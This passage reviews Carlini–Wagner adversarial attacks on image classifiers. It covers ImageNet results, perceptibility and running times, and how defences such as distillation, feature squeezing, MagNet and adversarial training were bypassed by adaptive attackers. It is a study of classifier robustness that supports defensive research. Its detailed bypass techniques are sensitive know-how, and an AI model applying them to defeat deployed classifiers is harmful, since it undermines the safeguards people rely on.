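The L∞ attack was more reliable mostly in comparison with the single-step fast gradient sign method, which reached a randomly chosen target class on 42% of MNIST images and 51% of CIFAR-10 images.

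### ImageNet

On ImageNet the three attacks again succeeded on every image:

| Measure | Untargeted | Random target | Least likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed by the L0 attack | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |
| Share of the image's 89,401 pixels | 0.05% | 0.46% | 5.8% |
| L2 distance of the L2 attack | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| L∞ distance of the L∞ attack | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |

The choice of target affects the pixel count far more than it affects the other distances. From the first column to the last, the count rises 108-fold, the L2 distance 7-fold and the L∞ distance 2.5-fold. Much of the difference between the increases in pixel count and L2 distance arises because L2 takes a square root, so changing a hundred times as many pixels by the same amount multiplies the L2 distance by only ten.

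Carlini and Wagner claim that their attacks do even better as the classification task gets harder. The L∞ results support this, since the average distortion falls from 0.16 on MNIST to 0.013 on CIFAR-10 and 0.006 on ImageNet. The L0 results support it only when measured as the share of the image changed, which falls from 2% on MNIST to 0.46% on ImageNet, while the number of pixels changed rises from 16 to 410. For the hardest target class, even the share rises, from 4.2% to 5.8%, although ImageNet has many more classes that could be hard to target. Carlini and Wagner themselves warn against directly comparing results for different models.

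The L∞ attack beat the iterative gradient sign method here on targeted attacks. The older method needed a maximum pixel change of 0.01 on average for a random target and 0.03 for the least likely one, and failed on 1% and 2% of images respectively. In the untargeted case, these two attacks and the single-step method all averaged 0.004. One brightness level is 1/255, or 0.0039, so an image file cannot store a smaller change and the test cannot show which of the three attacks is better.

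That floor also bears on the paper's most striking claim, that the L∞ attack can give an ImageNet image any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. Flipping the lowest bit changes a value by one level. The average of 0.006 for random targets is about 1.5 levels, so at least some images needed two levels or more, and the least likely targets needed about 2.5 on average. The claim is also stricter than a limit of one level, because flipping the lowest bit can move each value in only one direction. For example, 101 can become 100 but not 102, because raising it to 102 would change two bits. In the introduction to the first version, the claim is only that such changes can make Inception v3 misclassify images, which fits the untargeted average much better.

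JSMA's success rate on ImageNet is listed as zero only because Carlini and Wagner judged it too slow to run there. *Feature Squeezing* reports no ImageNet results for JSMA either, because the attack ran out of memory on a 64 GiB machine. In their 2016 experiments, Carlini and Wagner did run a version adapted to accept any wrong class. It succeeded on 95% of images, changing an average of 109 pixels, compared with 45.5 for their own attack. With a specific target class, it never succeeded.

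### Two results for the same attack

The 2016 version also gives a much lower pixel count for targeted L0 attacks on ImageNet.

| | 2016 version | 2017 version |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Inception v3 | Inception v3 |
| Target | random wrong class | random wrong class |
| Images | number not stated | 1,000, all classified correctly |
| L0, targeted | 93.7 pixels | 410 pixels |
| L0, untargeted | 45.5 pixels | 48 pixels |
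| L2, targeted | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| L∞, targeted | 0.005 | 0.006 |

Carlini and Wagner give no reason for the fourfold rise. The classifier and the rule for choosing targets are the same in both versions, and the untargeted count barely changed. The 2016 L2 attack did start from several random points, but this made its perturbations only 12% smaller on average.

A small or unusual sample of images is one possible explanation. The 2016 text describes choosing a target for each image in the test set, but Carlini and Wagner probably used far fewer than ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. At the ten minutes per image that *Feature Squeezing* later measured for the L0 attack, the full set would take almost a year on one graphics processor. The standard deviations also look odd, at 25.4 pixels for targeted attacks and 78.5 for untargeted ones, although the targeted attacks changed twice as many pixels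 on average. The 2017 figure of 410 is safer to cite because its sample is known.

On the smaller datasets, the L0 count fell from 22.3 to 16 pixels on MNIST and rose from 4.15 to 13 on CIFAR-10. The classifiers for these datasets had also changed. The 2016 CIFAR-10 network was more accurate, at 85%, and took a 24-by-24 crop of each image.

Other researchers have reproduced the high success rates. In *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) ran the released code on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Without a defence, all three targeted attacks succeeded on at least 99.9% of images. In the EAD experiments, the L2 attack's average distances were 12% higher than the 2017 figures on MNIST, 18% higher on CIFAR-10 and 26% lower on ImageNet. Differences of that size are unsurprising given newly trained networks and, for ImageNet,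 a sample of only 100 images.

### One set of images, three measures

Carlini and Wagner measured each attack only by the distance it minimises. *Feature Squeezing* measured every attack's images by all three distances. The attacks started from 100 correctly classified images from each dataset and targeted the next class in the list. The table gives the share of pixels changed, the L2 distance and the L∞ distance, in that order.

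| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 4.7%, 4.54, 0.996 | 1.9%, 2.10, 0.650 | 0.3%, 6.83, 0.898 |
| L2 | 44.0%, 2.87, 0.656 | 76.8%, 0.29, 0.034 | 32.3%, 0.67, 0.019 |
| L∞ | 49.1%, 4.09, 0.251 | 99.0%, 0.45, 0.012 | 85.0%, 1.31, 0.006 |

On every dataset, each attack achieves the smallest distance under the metric it minimizes. The L0 attack changes very few pixels, but it changes at least one of them by most of the brightness range. On ImageNet, its L2 distance is ten times that of the L2 attack.

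The MNIST distances are well above those in the 2017 paper, partly because this experiment tuned the attacks to produce confident misclassifications. The comparison with JSMA is also less favorable to the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack than in that paper. Both attacks changed 4.7% of pixels on MNIST, but JSMA succeeded on 71% of images with an average confidence of 75%, while the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on all of them with a confidence of 99.99%.

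The three attacks can't be ranked by the overall size of the changes they find, because their distances are in different units. The 2017 averages for MNIST are 16 pixels under L0, 1.76 under L2 and 0.16 under L∞. Dividing each average by the largest possible distance for a 784-pixel digit (784, 28 and 1, respectively) gives 2%, 6% and 16%. These percentages aren't a useful ranking either, because they make the L0 perturbations the smallest although they are the easiest to see.

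### What people notice

Carlini and Wagner inspected their adversarial images by eye to judge whether the changes were visible. On MNIST they noticed the L0 changes and a few of the L∞ changes. Turning a 7 into a 6 was the hardest case for all three attacks. On CIFAR-10 they could not tell the L2 or L∞ images from the originals.

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) measured how strong a perturbation must be for people to notice it. The study showed 42 people photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat at Inception v3's resolution, and had them strengthen a perturbation step by step until they could just see a difference. When the perturbation affected 96 scattered pixels of the panda, the median participant noticed it once each colour value in those pixels had changed by 31 of the 255 levels.

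The L0 attack makes much larger changes than that. On ImageNet, it changed about 150 pixels, typically by around 80 levels per colour value, judging by the averages in *Feature Squeezing*. Someone comparing the image with the original would probably notice. People can still miss very sparse changes, since many of Sen's participants never noticed a change of 128 levels to the red value of a single pixel.

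The L∞ attack spreads its perturbation over the whole image, and the most similar perturbation in the study is the fast gradient sign pattern. The median participant noticed that pattern on the panda at an L1 distance of about 1.07 million levels, or roughly 4 levels per colour value. On ImageNet, the L∞ attack's largest change to a colour value averages 1.5 levels for a random target and 2.5 for the least likely one, so most people would probably not notice either perturbation.

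Sen and colleagues also found that none of these distances can define what people notice, because they all ignore the position of a change. The team changed 288 red values in the cat photograph, at random places in one version and around the eyes in another. At equal strength, the two perturbations have the same L0, L1, L2 and L∞ distances, but the median participant noticed the change around the eyes at a strength of 37 levels and the scattered one at 62.

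### Running time

Carlini and Wagner declined to publish exact running times because they had not optimised the attacks equally. Their L2 attack processes hundreds of images at once on a graphics processor, which makes it 10 to 100 times faster. They did not parallelise the L0 and L∞ attacks, and Carlini's L0 script processes images one at a time.

*Feature Squeezing* timed the released code on a single GTX 1080 graphics card, in seconds per image:

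| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.3 | 10 | 21 |
| L∞ | 51 | 225 | 211 |
| L0 | 69 | 367 | 608 |

The L∞ attack appears 170 times slower than the L2 attack on MNIST and 10 times slower on ImageNet. Most of the MNIST gap is probably due to the L2 attack running in parallel, since small digits fit easily into large batches. Comparing the L0 and L∞ attacks is more informative because neither runs in parallel. The gap between their running times widens from about a third on MNIST to almost threefold on ImageNet, where the L0 attack has far more pixels to freeze.

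Other researchers reported longer run times on ImageNet than the few minutes per image that Carlini and Wagner reported. In the *Feature Squeezing* tests, the L0 attack took 16 minutes per image when aimed at the least likely class. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) reports about 5 minutes for the L2 attack and 40 for the L∞ attack.

The running time is acceptable for an attacker who needs one image, but it limits how many images researchers can test. Xu and colleagues stopped at 1,000 images per dataset because the L0 and L∞ attacks each took about two minutes per image. At that rate, running both attacks on both datasets, with and without a target, would have taken about 11 days. They used only 100 images per dataset in their larger comparison of eleven attacks.

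## Tests against defended classifiers

Carlini and Wagner built their attacks to test defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Other researchers then used the attacks against other defences, with results that depend heavily on what the attacker knows. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, distinguish a static attacker, who makes adversarial examples for the undefended network and hopes they survive the defence, from an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack to beat it.

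### Defensive distillation

Distillation changes how a network is trained by adding a temperature T to the softmax:

probability of class i = e^(Zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(Zⱼ/T).

An ordinary network has T = 1. At T = 100, two logits of 7 and 3 give probabilities of 51% and 49%, so a high temperature makes a network's output much less decisive. The defence uses it in four steps:

1. Train a first network at T = 100.
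2. Run that network on the training images, still at T = 100, and record its probabilities as "soft labels". A handwritten 7 might get 80% for 7 and 20% for 1.
3. Train a second network of the same size on the soft labels, again at T = 100.
4. Use the second network at T = 1.

The inventors hoped that soft labels would keep the second network from overfitting its training data. Distillation mainly increases the size of the logits. Training divides them by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger, and they are no longer divided at T = 1. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of an image's logits summed to an average of 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one.

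Logits that large defeat attacks that work from probabilities. If the correct class used to lead by 5, it now leads by 500, and the other class has a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the probability and its gradient both round to zero, leaving the attack no direction to follow. This is a fault in the arithmetic, and dividing the logits by 100 before the softmax repairs the method of Szegedy and colleagues. It does not repair the fast gradient sign method, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

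Both versions of JSMA fail. JSMA-F uses probabilities and fails because of the rounding. JSMA-Z avoids that problem by using the logits, but it still fails. Carlini and Wagner attribute its failure to giving every wrong class equal weight, an effect they say the larger logits magnify. That can't be the whole explanation, because if distillation multiplied every logit by exactly 100, the rates α and β would both grow 100-fold and every pair of pixels would score 10,000 times higher, so JSMA-Z would pick the same pixels as before. Distillation must also change the logits relative to one another.

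Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, broke defensive distillation with a repaired JSMA. They divided the logits by T, used the resulting probabilities, and scored pixels by α − β instead of the product. On the distilled network, the attack reached the chosen class for 96.4% of MNIST digits, changing 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network it succeeded for 86% and changed 45 pixels, so the distilled network was, if anything, easier to attack.

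The Carlini–Wagner loss does not need to be modified. Multiplying the logits by 100 multiplies f by 100, and making the trade-off constant c 100 times smaller restores the original problem. In the four-pixel example, the loss becomes max(500 − 100 w·δ, 0). The solution stays the same, and the smallest c that works falls from 1/3 to 1/300. The search for c makes this adjustment automatically.

Carlini and Wagner ran all three attacks on distilled networks, and each attack succeeded on every image. The table gives the average distances before and after distillation when the target was a randomly chosen wrong class.

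| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 → 19 | 13 → 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 → 2.2 | 0.33 → 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 → 0.18 | 0.013 → 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value, with the L0 and L2 attacks doing slightly worse and the L∞ attack about the same. That is a fair summary of the MNIST results, but on CIFAR-10 the L2 distance rose by 82% and the L∞ distance by 77%. The changes to the images are still tiny (an L∞ distance of 0.023 is about six brightness levels), and the comparison used only one distilled network per dataset, so the rise could be due to chance in training. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner also trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found no relation between temperature and L2 distance.

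One entry in the results for distilled networks is almost certainly a misprint. For the easiest wrong class on CIFAR-10, the paper lists an average L∞ distance of 0.002, less than a quarter of the undefended 0.0092, although the average and hardest classes both need larger changes after distillation. The listed distance is also only half the smallest change an image file can store. At least half the images would therefore have to need no change at all, but the undefended network misclassified only a fifth. If the ratio between the easiest and average classes were the same as before distillation, the figure would be about 0.016.

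Distillation also failed against adversarial examples made without using the distilled network. Carlini and Wagner raised the confidence parameter κ of the L2 attack on an ordinary MNIST network and tested the resulting examples on a distilled one. At κ = 40, nearly all of them fooled it. A κ of 20 was enough for examples to transfer this reliably between two ordinary networks.

Tests of later defences have repeated the mistake of computing the attacker's loss from probabilities. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a defence that combines the outputs of several networks and passes the result through a sigmoid, a logarithm and a softmax. The attacker's loss then takes another logarithm, which makes the calculation numerically very unstable. The defenders reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 0.031 per colour value. Removing the sigmoid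 and the first logarithm, and switching to the Carlini–Wagner loss, brought accuracy below 20%. Targeting every wrong class from several starting points brought it below 5%.

Rescaling the logits is not always enough. In another defence from the same study, the largest logit was near 0 and the rest near −200, much as in a distilled network. Dividing the logits by a constant lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. A loss based on the distances that this classifier compares lowered it to under 0.5%.

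### Feature squeezing

Feature squeezing simplifies the image without changing the network. One filter reduces the number of brightness levels, and on MNIST the strongest setting makes every pixel black or white. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of a small block around it. Xu and colleagues ran all three Carlini–Wagner attacks on undefended networks and then passed the resulting images through a 2-by-2 median filter, so the attacks did not take the filter into account. The table gives the share of images that the network still assigned to the target class, followed by the share that it now classified correctly.

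| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 2.2%, 87.9% | 3.3%, 67.2% |
| L∞ | 1.1%, 93.6% | 3.7%, 67.0% |
| L0 | 5.7%, 75.8% | 2.8%, 70.2% |

With the filter, only 5.7% of the L0 digits still produced the class the attacker wanted, but 24% were still misclassified. The filter also reduced accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 78.3% to 73.0%.

The larger study, *Feature Squeezing*, compared several filters, again with a static attacker. These are the accuracies on images aimed at the next class in the list:

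| Filter | L2 attack | L∞ attack | L0 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, black or white only | 83% | 100% | 0% |
| MNIST, 2-by-2 median | 51% | 70% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, 16 levels per colour | 84% | 69% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2-by-2 median | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| ImageNet, 2-by-2 median | 81% | 75% | 85% |

Rounding each pixel to black or white reverses any change that doesn't move the pixel past mid-grey. This undoes every change the L∞ attack makes to a typical digit, but the L0 attack turns pixels from black almost to white, and rounding makes them fully white. The median filter, by contrast, removes isolated pixels however much they have changed.

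On MNIST, the median filter restored 76% of L0 adversarial digits in the first experiment but 39% in the second, probably because the second experiment tuned the attacks for confident misclassifications. Even a static attacker could get past the filter more often by requiring a wider misclassification margin.

Xu and colleagues therefore recommend using the filters to detect attacks. For each filter, their detector adds up the absolute differences between the network's probabilities before and after filtering, which gives a score from 0 to 2. It rejects the image if the highest score exceeds a threshold, which they set to reject at most 5% of ordinary images. The detector caught 91% of L0 examples and all L∞ examples on MNIST, and about 98% of each on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

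#### Raising the confidence

The detector misses an adversarial image if the target's logit leads every other by a large enough margin both before and after filtering. If the lead is at least m both times, then with ten classes the other nine have a combined probability below 9e^(−m) each time, and the score can't exceed 18e^(−m). The MNIST threshold is 0.0029, so a lead of 9 is always enough to pass. An attacker can aim for a larger lead on the unfiltered image and hope that at least 9 remains after filtering.

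In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) raised κ in the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack and in EAD, without building the feature-squeezing filters into either attack. They used 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table shows how often untargeted MNIST examples fooled the network and passed the detector.

| κ | Carlini–Wagner L2 | EAD |
|---|---|---|
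| 10 | 0% | 24% |
| 20 | 15% | 80% |
| 30 | 64% | 95% |
| 40 | 87% | 97% |

The original tests of the detector had used κ = 10. Sharma and Chen write that EAD beat the L2 attack in all cases, but their CIFAR-10 results don't support that. In the untargeted tests, 78% of examples from both attacks evaded the detector at κ = 30, and at κ = 50 the rates were 96% for the L2 attack and 94% for EAD. The L2 attack also had smaller L2 distances at both settings. EAD's advantage is clear only on MNIST, where it comes from very large changes to a few pixels. At κ = 40 the largest change averaged 0.97, so the claim of "minimal visual distortion" rests on how the sample images look.

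#### An attacker who knows the filters

Warren He and colleagues built the defence into the L2 attack. Their version runs two copies of the network, one on the image and one on its median-filtered version, and follows the gradients of both. Reducing the number of brightness levels leaves no useful gradient, so the attack checks after each step whether the current image also passes that filter. It also restarts from random points near the original. It got past the whole detector on every image, at an average L2 distance of 4.76 on MNIST and 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Without a defence, the distances were 1.38 and 0.21.

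The median filter on its own gave no protection. On MNIST, attacks on a network with a 3-by-3 filter needed an average distance of 1.29, slightly less than attacks on the same network without the filter.

The CIFAR-10 results also show that checking after each step is a crude way to search. Fooling the network through the brightness filter alone took an average distance of 0.95, more than the 0.60 needed to beat both filters and the detector together. An image that passes the detector should nearly always fool the network through the brightness filter too, so the first search must have missed much smaller changes that would have worked.

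In reply, *Feature Squeezing* ran He and colleagues' code against a different MNIST network, with a much stricter threshold of 0.0029 instead of 0.3076. The success rate fell to 68% for untargeted attacks and 24% for attacks targeting the least likely class. Randomly varying the cutoff between black and white lowered these rates to 17% and 8%, but they rose to 47% and 29% when the attacker prepared for several cutoffs at once.

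The study's strongest claim is that the attack almost never works if no pixel may change by more than 0.3. To test this, the researchers ran an attack that minimised L2 distance, then clipped its perturbations to 0.3. Untargeted success was 1% and targeted success was zero. Shirian and colleagues' results for L1 attacks suggest that an attack that stayed within the limit from the start might have done much better.

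### Filters and detectors aimed at L0

The L0 attack leaves a few pixels with very large changes, and two defences from 2018 try to exploit that pattern.

In *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018) build on the idea behind JPEG compression that a small number of wave patterns can describe most of a natural image. Their algorithm estimates both the clean image and the attacker's changes. It subtracts the estimated changes from the input and keeps only the strongest wave patterns (40 for MNIST) as the new clean image. It then subtracts that image from the input and keeps only the largest differences as the new estimated changes. After several rounds, a network trained on compressed images classifies the result. Bafna and colleagues prove a limit on the error that depends on how many pixels the attacker changed but not on the size of the changes.

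On L0 examples made by a static attacker, the algorithm raised accuracy from 0% to 72.8% on MNIST and from 0% to 85.7% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. The network scored 87.8% on unaltered Fashion-MNIST images. The algorithm had some help in this experiment, because it was given the exact number of pixels changed in each image.

The defence has a usable gradient, because gradients pass through the largest values, which it keeps. Bafna and colleagues believed it had none, so they thought it unclear how anyone could attack it directly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* placed the algorithm in front of the network, treated the two as a single classifier and ran the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack on it without further changes. The attack succeeded with a median of 14.8 changed pixels.

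The study compares this figure of 14.8 pixels with 15 pixels for an undefended network and concludes that the defence does nothing. The comparison favours the attack a little, because the new attack was untargeted and the closest match in Carlini and Wagner's 2017 results is the average of 8.5 pixels for the easiest wrong class. The defence may therefore have made the attacker change a few more pixels, although the networks and the averages differ. In any case, 14.8 pixels is under 2% of the image.

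The original results contained a warning sign. Bafna and colleagues reported 78% accuracy after JSMA had changed 55 pixels of a digit, but earlier research had found that changing 25 well-chosen pixels can alter which digit a person sees.

In *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples*, Zuo, Yang and colleagues (2018) use a filter to mark pixels with very low or very high colour values. The filter leaves out those in large connected areas, such as a bright sky, and fills in the remaining marked pixels from their surroundings. A second network then compares the image before and after this repair to detect tampering.

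Against a static attacker using the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack, the repair alone raised accuracy from 0% to 87.3% on CIFAR-10 and to 88.2% on MNIST. A median filter reached 79.8% accuracy on the same CIFAR-10 images. When Zuo and colleagues trained the detector on both L0 and JSMA examples, it caught 98.4% of L0 examples on CIFAR-10 and wrongly rejected 2% of ordinary images. On MNIST, it caught 99.1% of L0 examples and wrongly rejected 0.4% of ordinary images.

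Zuo and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, which succeeded on only 7 of 100 images. Like He and colleagues' attack on the brightness filter, it repaired the image after each step, checked whether the result still fooled the network, and reran the search up to ten times if it didn't. The gradients used in the search didn't account for the repair, so the attack could find images that survived it only by chance.

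A more direct attack would stop pixels from becoming extreme. About 90% of the pixels that the L0 attack changes end up with extreme values, because nothing in the attack discourages them. On CIFAR-10, the repair worked best when it marked values below 0.1 or above 0.7. An attacker could keep every changed value between those thresholds, which would leave the filter little to mark. Such an attack would need to change more pixels, but how many more is an open question. Zuo and colleagues say they have not tried attacks that add the defence to the loss.

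### EAD against MagNet

MagNet defends a classifier with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. The autoencoder is trained only on ordinary images, so it rebuilds those well and unusual images badly. MagNet rejects an image if the rebuilt version differs too much from the original, or if the classifier's outputs for the two differ too much. Otherwise it passes the rebuilt version to the classifier. The rejection step is meant to catch large perturbations, and the rebuilding is meant to remove small ones.

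A static attacker using the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack rarely got past MagNet on MNIST, at any confidence level. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) repeated that test with EAD in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*. They made untargeted examples for 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset, raising κ in steps of 5, and counted an attack as successful if MagNet neither rejected the image nor restored its correct class. The table gives each attack's success rate at its best κ, with the average L2 distance.

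| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 10%, 1.48 | 52%, 0.13 |
| EAD, β = 0.001 | 46%, 2.17 | 69%, 0.24 |
| EAD, β = 0.1 | 90%, 2.80 | 79%, 0.68 |

On MNIST, the type of perturbation clearly matters, and larger changes to the images do not explain EAD's success. EAD's perturbations were up to five times longer under L2, but raising κ also lengthens the L2 attack's perturbations, and MagNet still stopped at least 90% of those. The type may matter because an autoencoder trained to rebuild whole digits smooths away faint, widespread changes more easily than a few strong marks.

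The experiment has two weaknesses. Lu and colleagues couldn't reproduce the strong results in the original MagNet paper, even with the published settings, so they attacked a version they had trained themselves. Their L1 distances are also unusable as printed, because for most of the EAD settings on MNIST they are smaller than the L2 distances, which is mathematically impossible.

The L2 attack can also beat MagNet when the attacker knows that the defender uses an autoencoder. Lu and colleagues describe earlier work in which Carlini and Wagner modified their attack for this case, without knowing the autoencoder's exact parameters. With EAD, an attacker can succeed without knowing that the defence exists.

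### EAD against adversarial training

Adversarial training generates new adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. The best-known early version comes from Aleksander Madry's group at MIT, which trained an MNIST network to withstand any change of up to 0.3 per pixel. The group then invited other researchers to attack the network within that limit.

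In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017), Sharma and Chen took up the Madry challenge but dropped its L∞ limit. They used EAD to make examples that fooled the network but, in their view, looked little different from the originals. They argued that L∞ alone is a poor measure of visible change.

One objection is that the network was never meant to resist those examples, because EAD does not limit the change to individual pixels. In the feature-squeezing tests, its largest change to a pixel in an MNIST digit averaged 0.88 even at the lowest confidence level, nearly three times the 0.3 that Madry's group allowed. Exceeding that limit can defeat such a network without any L1 penalty. *Feature Squeezing* reports that a network trained by the Madry group's method at 0.3 had an accuracy of 14.84% against an ordinary L∞ attack at 0.4.

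The objection is right about what the network was trained to resist, but that training covers only changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.3 is within this limit and gives an L1 distance of 235 and an L2 distance of 8.4, while changing a single pixel by 0.31 is outside it. The EAD examples just mentioned had average L1 and L2 distances of 11 and 2.3, far smaller than those of some changes the network is trained to resist.

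### Whether L2 robustness is enough

Carlini and Wagner advise defenders to concentrate on L2 because "a defense that prevents our L2 attack will prevent our other attacks". There is a good argument for this if "prevents" means that the attack finds no adversarial example at any distance. The L0 attack's first round is an L2 attack, so if that round fails, the whole attack fails. The L∞ attack uses the same loss, and its first round sets no real limit on the change. A defence that leaves the L2 attack without a useful gradient will probably leave the other two without one as well.

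None of the defences above stopped an adaptive L2 attack in that sense. A defence usually makes the attacker change the image more, and a larger minimum L2 distance also guarantees larger minimum distances under the other measures. Suppose that no perturbation with an L2 distance below r can fool a network. In a grey image, changing k pixels by at most 1 each gives an L2 distance of at most √k, so the attacker must change at least r² pixels. Similarly, changing all n pixels by at most ε gives an L2 distance of at most ε√n, so some pixel must change by at least r/√n.

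These guarantees are weak. On the distilled MNIST network, the L2 attack needed an average distance of 2.2. Even if that were the true minimum for every image, it would guarantee only that an attacker has to change at least 5 pixels, and at least one pixel by 0.08 or more. The L0 attack needed to change 19 pixels, and the L∞ attack needed a maximum change of 0.18.

For colour images, the L0 guarantee is very weak. Completely changing all three values of one pixel can give an L2 distance of 1.7, so the distilled CIFAR-10 network's average of 0.60 doesn't rule out a successful single-pixel change. To guarantee that an attacker must change 13 pixels, the number the L0 attack needed on the undefended network, r would have to be about 6.2, nearly 20 times the undefended L2 distance.

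Experiments with static attackers support this. Rounding MNIST digits to black and white restored 83% of the L2 examples but none of the L0 examples. MagNet, also on MNIST, stopped 90% of L2 examples but only 10% of EAD's. Testing either defence only with ready-made L2 examples would have made it look much stronger than it was. Distillation also had an uneven effect, raising the L2 distance on CIFAR-10 by 82% but the L0 distance by only 15%.

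Carlini and Wagner advise running the L2 attack on the defended system itself, and adaptive L2 attacks beat both the rounding filter and MagNet. A defender who followed this advice would have rejected both without an L0 or L1 attack. The L2 attack is therefore a good first test, and a defence that fails it needs no further testing. Passing it is much less conclusive, particularly about robustness to L0 attacks.

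Robustness to sparse changes probably requires training aimed at them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* suggests training against L1 attacks as one way to resist L0 attacks, and leaves finding a method designed for L0 itself as an exercise.

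## How close the attacks come to the smallest possible change

Every successful attack gives an upper bound on the smallest change that fools a classifier. If an attack succeeds by changing no pixel by more than 0.04, the true minimum is at most 0.04, but it could be 0.03 or 0.003. A lower bound requires a proof that no change below it works. A failed attack doesn't prove this, because its gradient descent may have got stuck. Verification programs can prove lower bounds, and on small networks they can narrow the gap between the bounds enough to show how far an attack's result is above the minimum.

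### Finding the exact minimum

Exact verification works on networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which turn an input z into max(z, 0). A ReLU is either off, with an output of 0, or on, with an output of z. If the state of every unit is fixed, the network's logits are linear functions of the pixels, and linear programming can search all the images that produce those states. But a network with only 72 ReLUs has 2⁷² combinations of states, or about 5 × 10²¹, which is too many to search one by one. A complete verifier rules out most of them in large groups and, given enough time, always reaches a definite answer.

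*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used Reluplex, a complete verifier, to search for the smallest distance at which an adversarial example exists. Given an image, a target class and a distance, Reluplex either returns an adversarial example within that distance or proves that none exists. The search starts with an interval from 0 to the distance of an example found by the Carlini–Wagner attack. It tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the minimum, and repeats until the interval is no wider than 0.001.

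In the toy problem with four black pixels, the L∞ attack guarantees a largest change of 0.531, and the true minimum is 0.5. A verifier starting from 0.531 would prove that no attack works at 0.266, 0.399, 0.465 or 0.498. These four results would place the minimum between 0.498 and 0.531, and six more would narrow that interval to less than 0.001.

Reluplex originally handled only L∞, which just limits each pixel separately. The L1 distance needs absolute values, and Carlini and colleagues built them from ReLUs:

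max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b, and so |z| = max(z, −z) = ReLU(2z) − z.

For z = 0.3 this gives 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, and for z = −0.3 it gives 0 + 0.3 = 0.3. The encoding adds one ReLU for each of the 784 pixels, which slows the verifier. The L1 search also needs more steps because the distances are larger. Narrowing an interval of 7.5 to 0.001 takes 13 halvings, compared with 6 for an interval of 0.06.

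The extra ReLUs were probably avoidable. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) gives each pixel a helper variable tᵢ that must be at least δᵢ and at least −δᵢ, and minimises the sum of the tᵢ. Minimising the sum makes each tᵢ equal to |δᵢ|, so linear constraints are enough.

### The gaps in the 2017 study

Carlini and colleagues trained an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 24 ReLUs each, which reached 97% accuracy, and a second version with the Madry group's adversarial training. For each of 10 test images, they targeted all nine wrong classes, giving 90 runs per network and distance metric. The table covers only the runs that Reluplex finished.

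| Network and distance | Runs finished | Attack's average | True average | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Plain, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The last column averages the percentage gaps of the individual runs. In the bottom row, the average distances differ by only 1.2%, so the larger percentage gaps must have occurred mostly where small changes were enough. The paper calls these percentages improvements over the attack. If they are shares of the attack's distance, an 11.6% gap means the attack's change was about 13% larger than necessary. On the plain network, the L∞ gap of 0.004 is about one brightness level.

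Carlini and colleagues disregard the 34.9% figure because it rests on six runs. Unfinished runs also limit the L∞ result on the plain network. The attack's average distance was 0.042 in the finished runs but 0.063 over all 90, so it must have been about 0.078 in the 52 unfinished ones. The exact results therefore come mostly from the easier cases, and the gap between the attack's distance and the smallest possible change is unknown for the harder ones.

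In many runs, the gap was much larger than average, and the smallest adversarial perturbation was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. When Carlini and colleagues moved the starting image slightly towards the true solution, gradient descent found it, but random steps did not help much. Poor results also clustered by image. For one image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the true L∞ minimum was 21% to 47% below the attack's result, depending on the target class. In the most extreme such cases, gradient descent had initially moved away from the best solution for most targets.

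Carlini and colleagues take the results as support for the Madry group's view that gradient-based attacks are close to the best possible. The averages fit that view for this network. But a researcher measuring the robustness of a single image could still overestimate it by a wide margin, and restarting the attack from random points would not reliably reveal the error.

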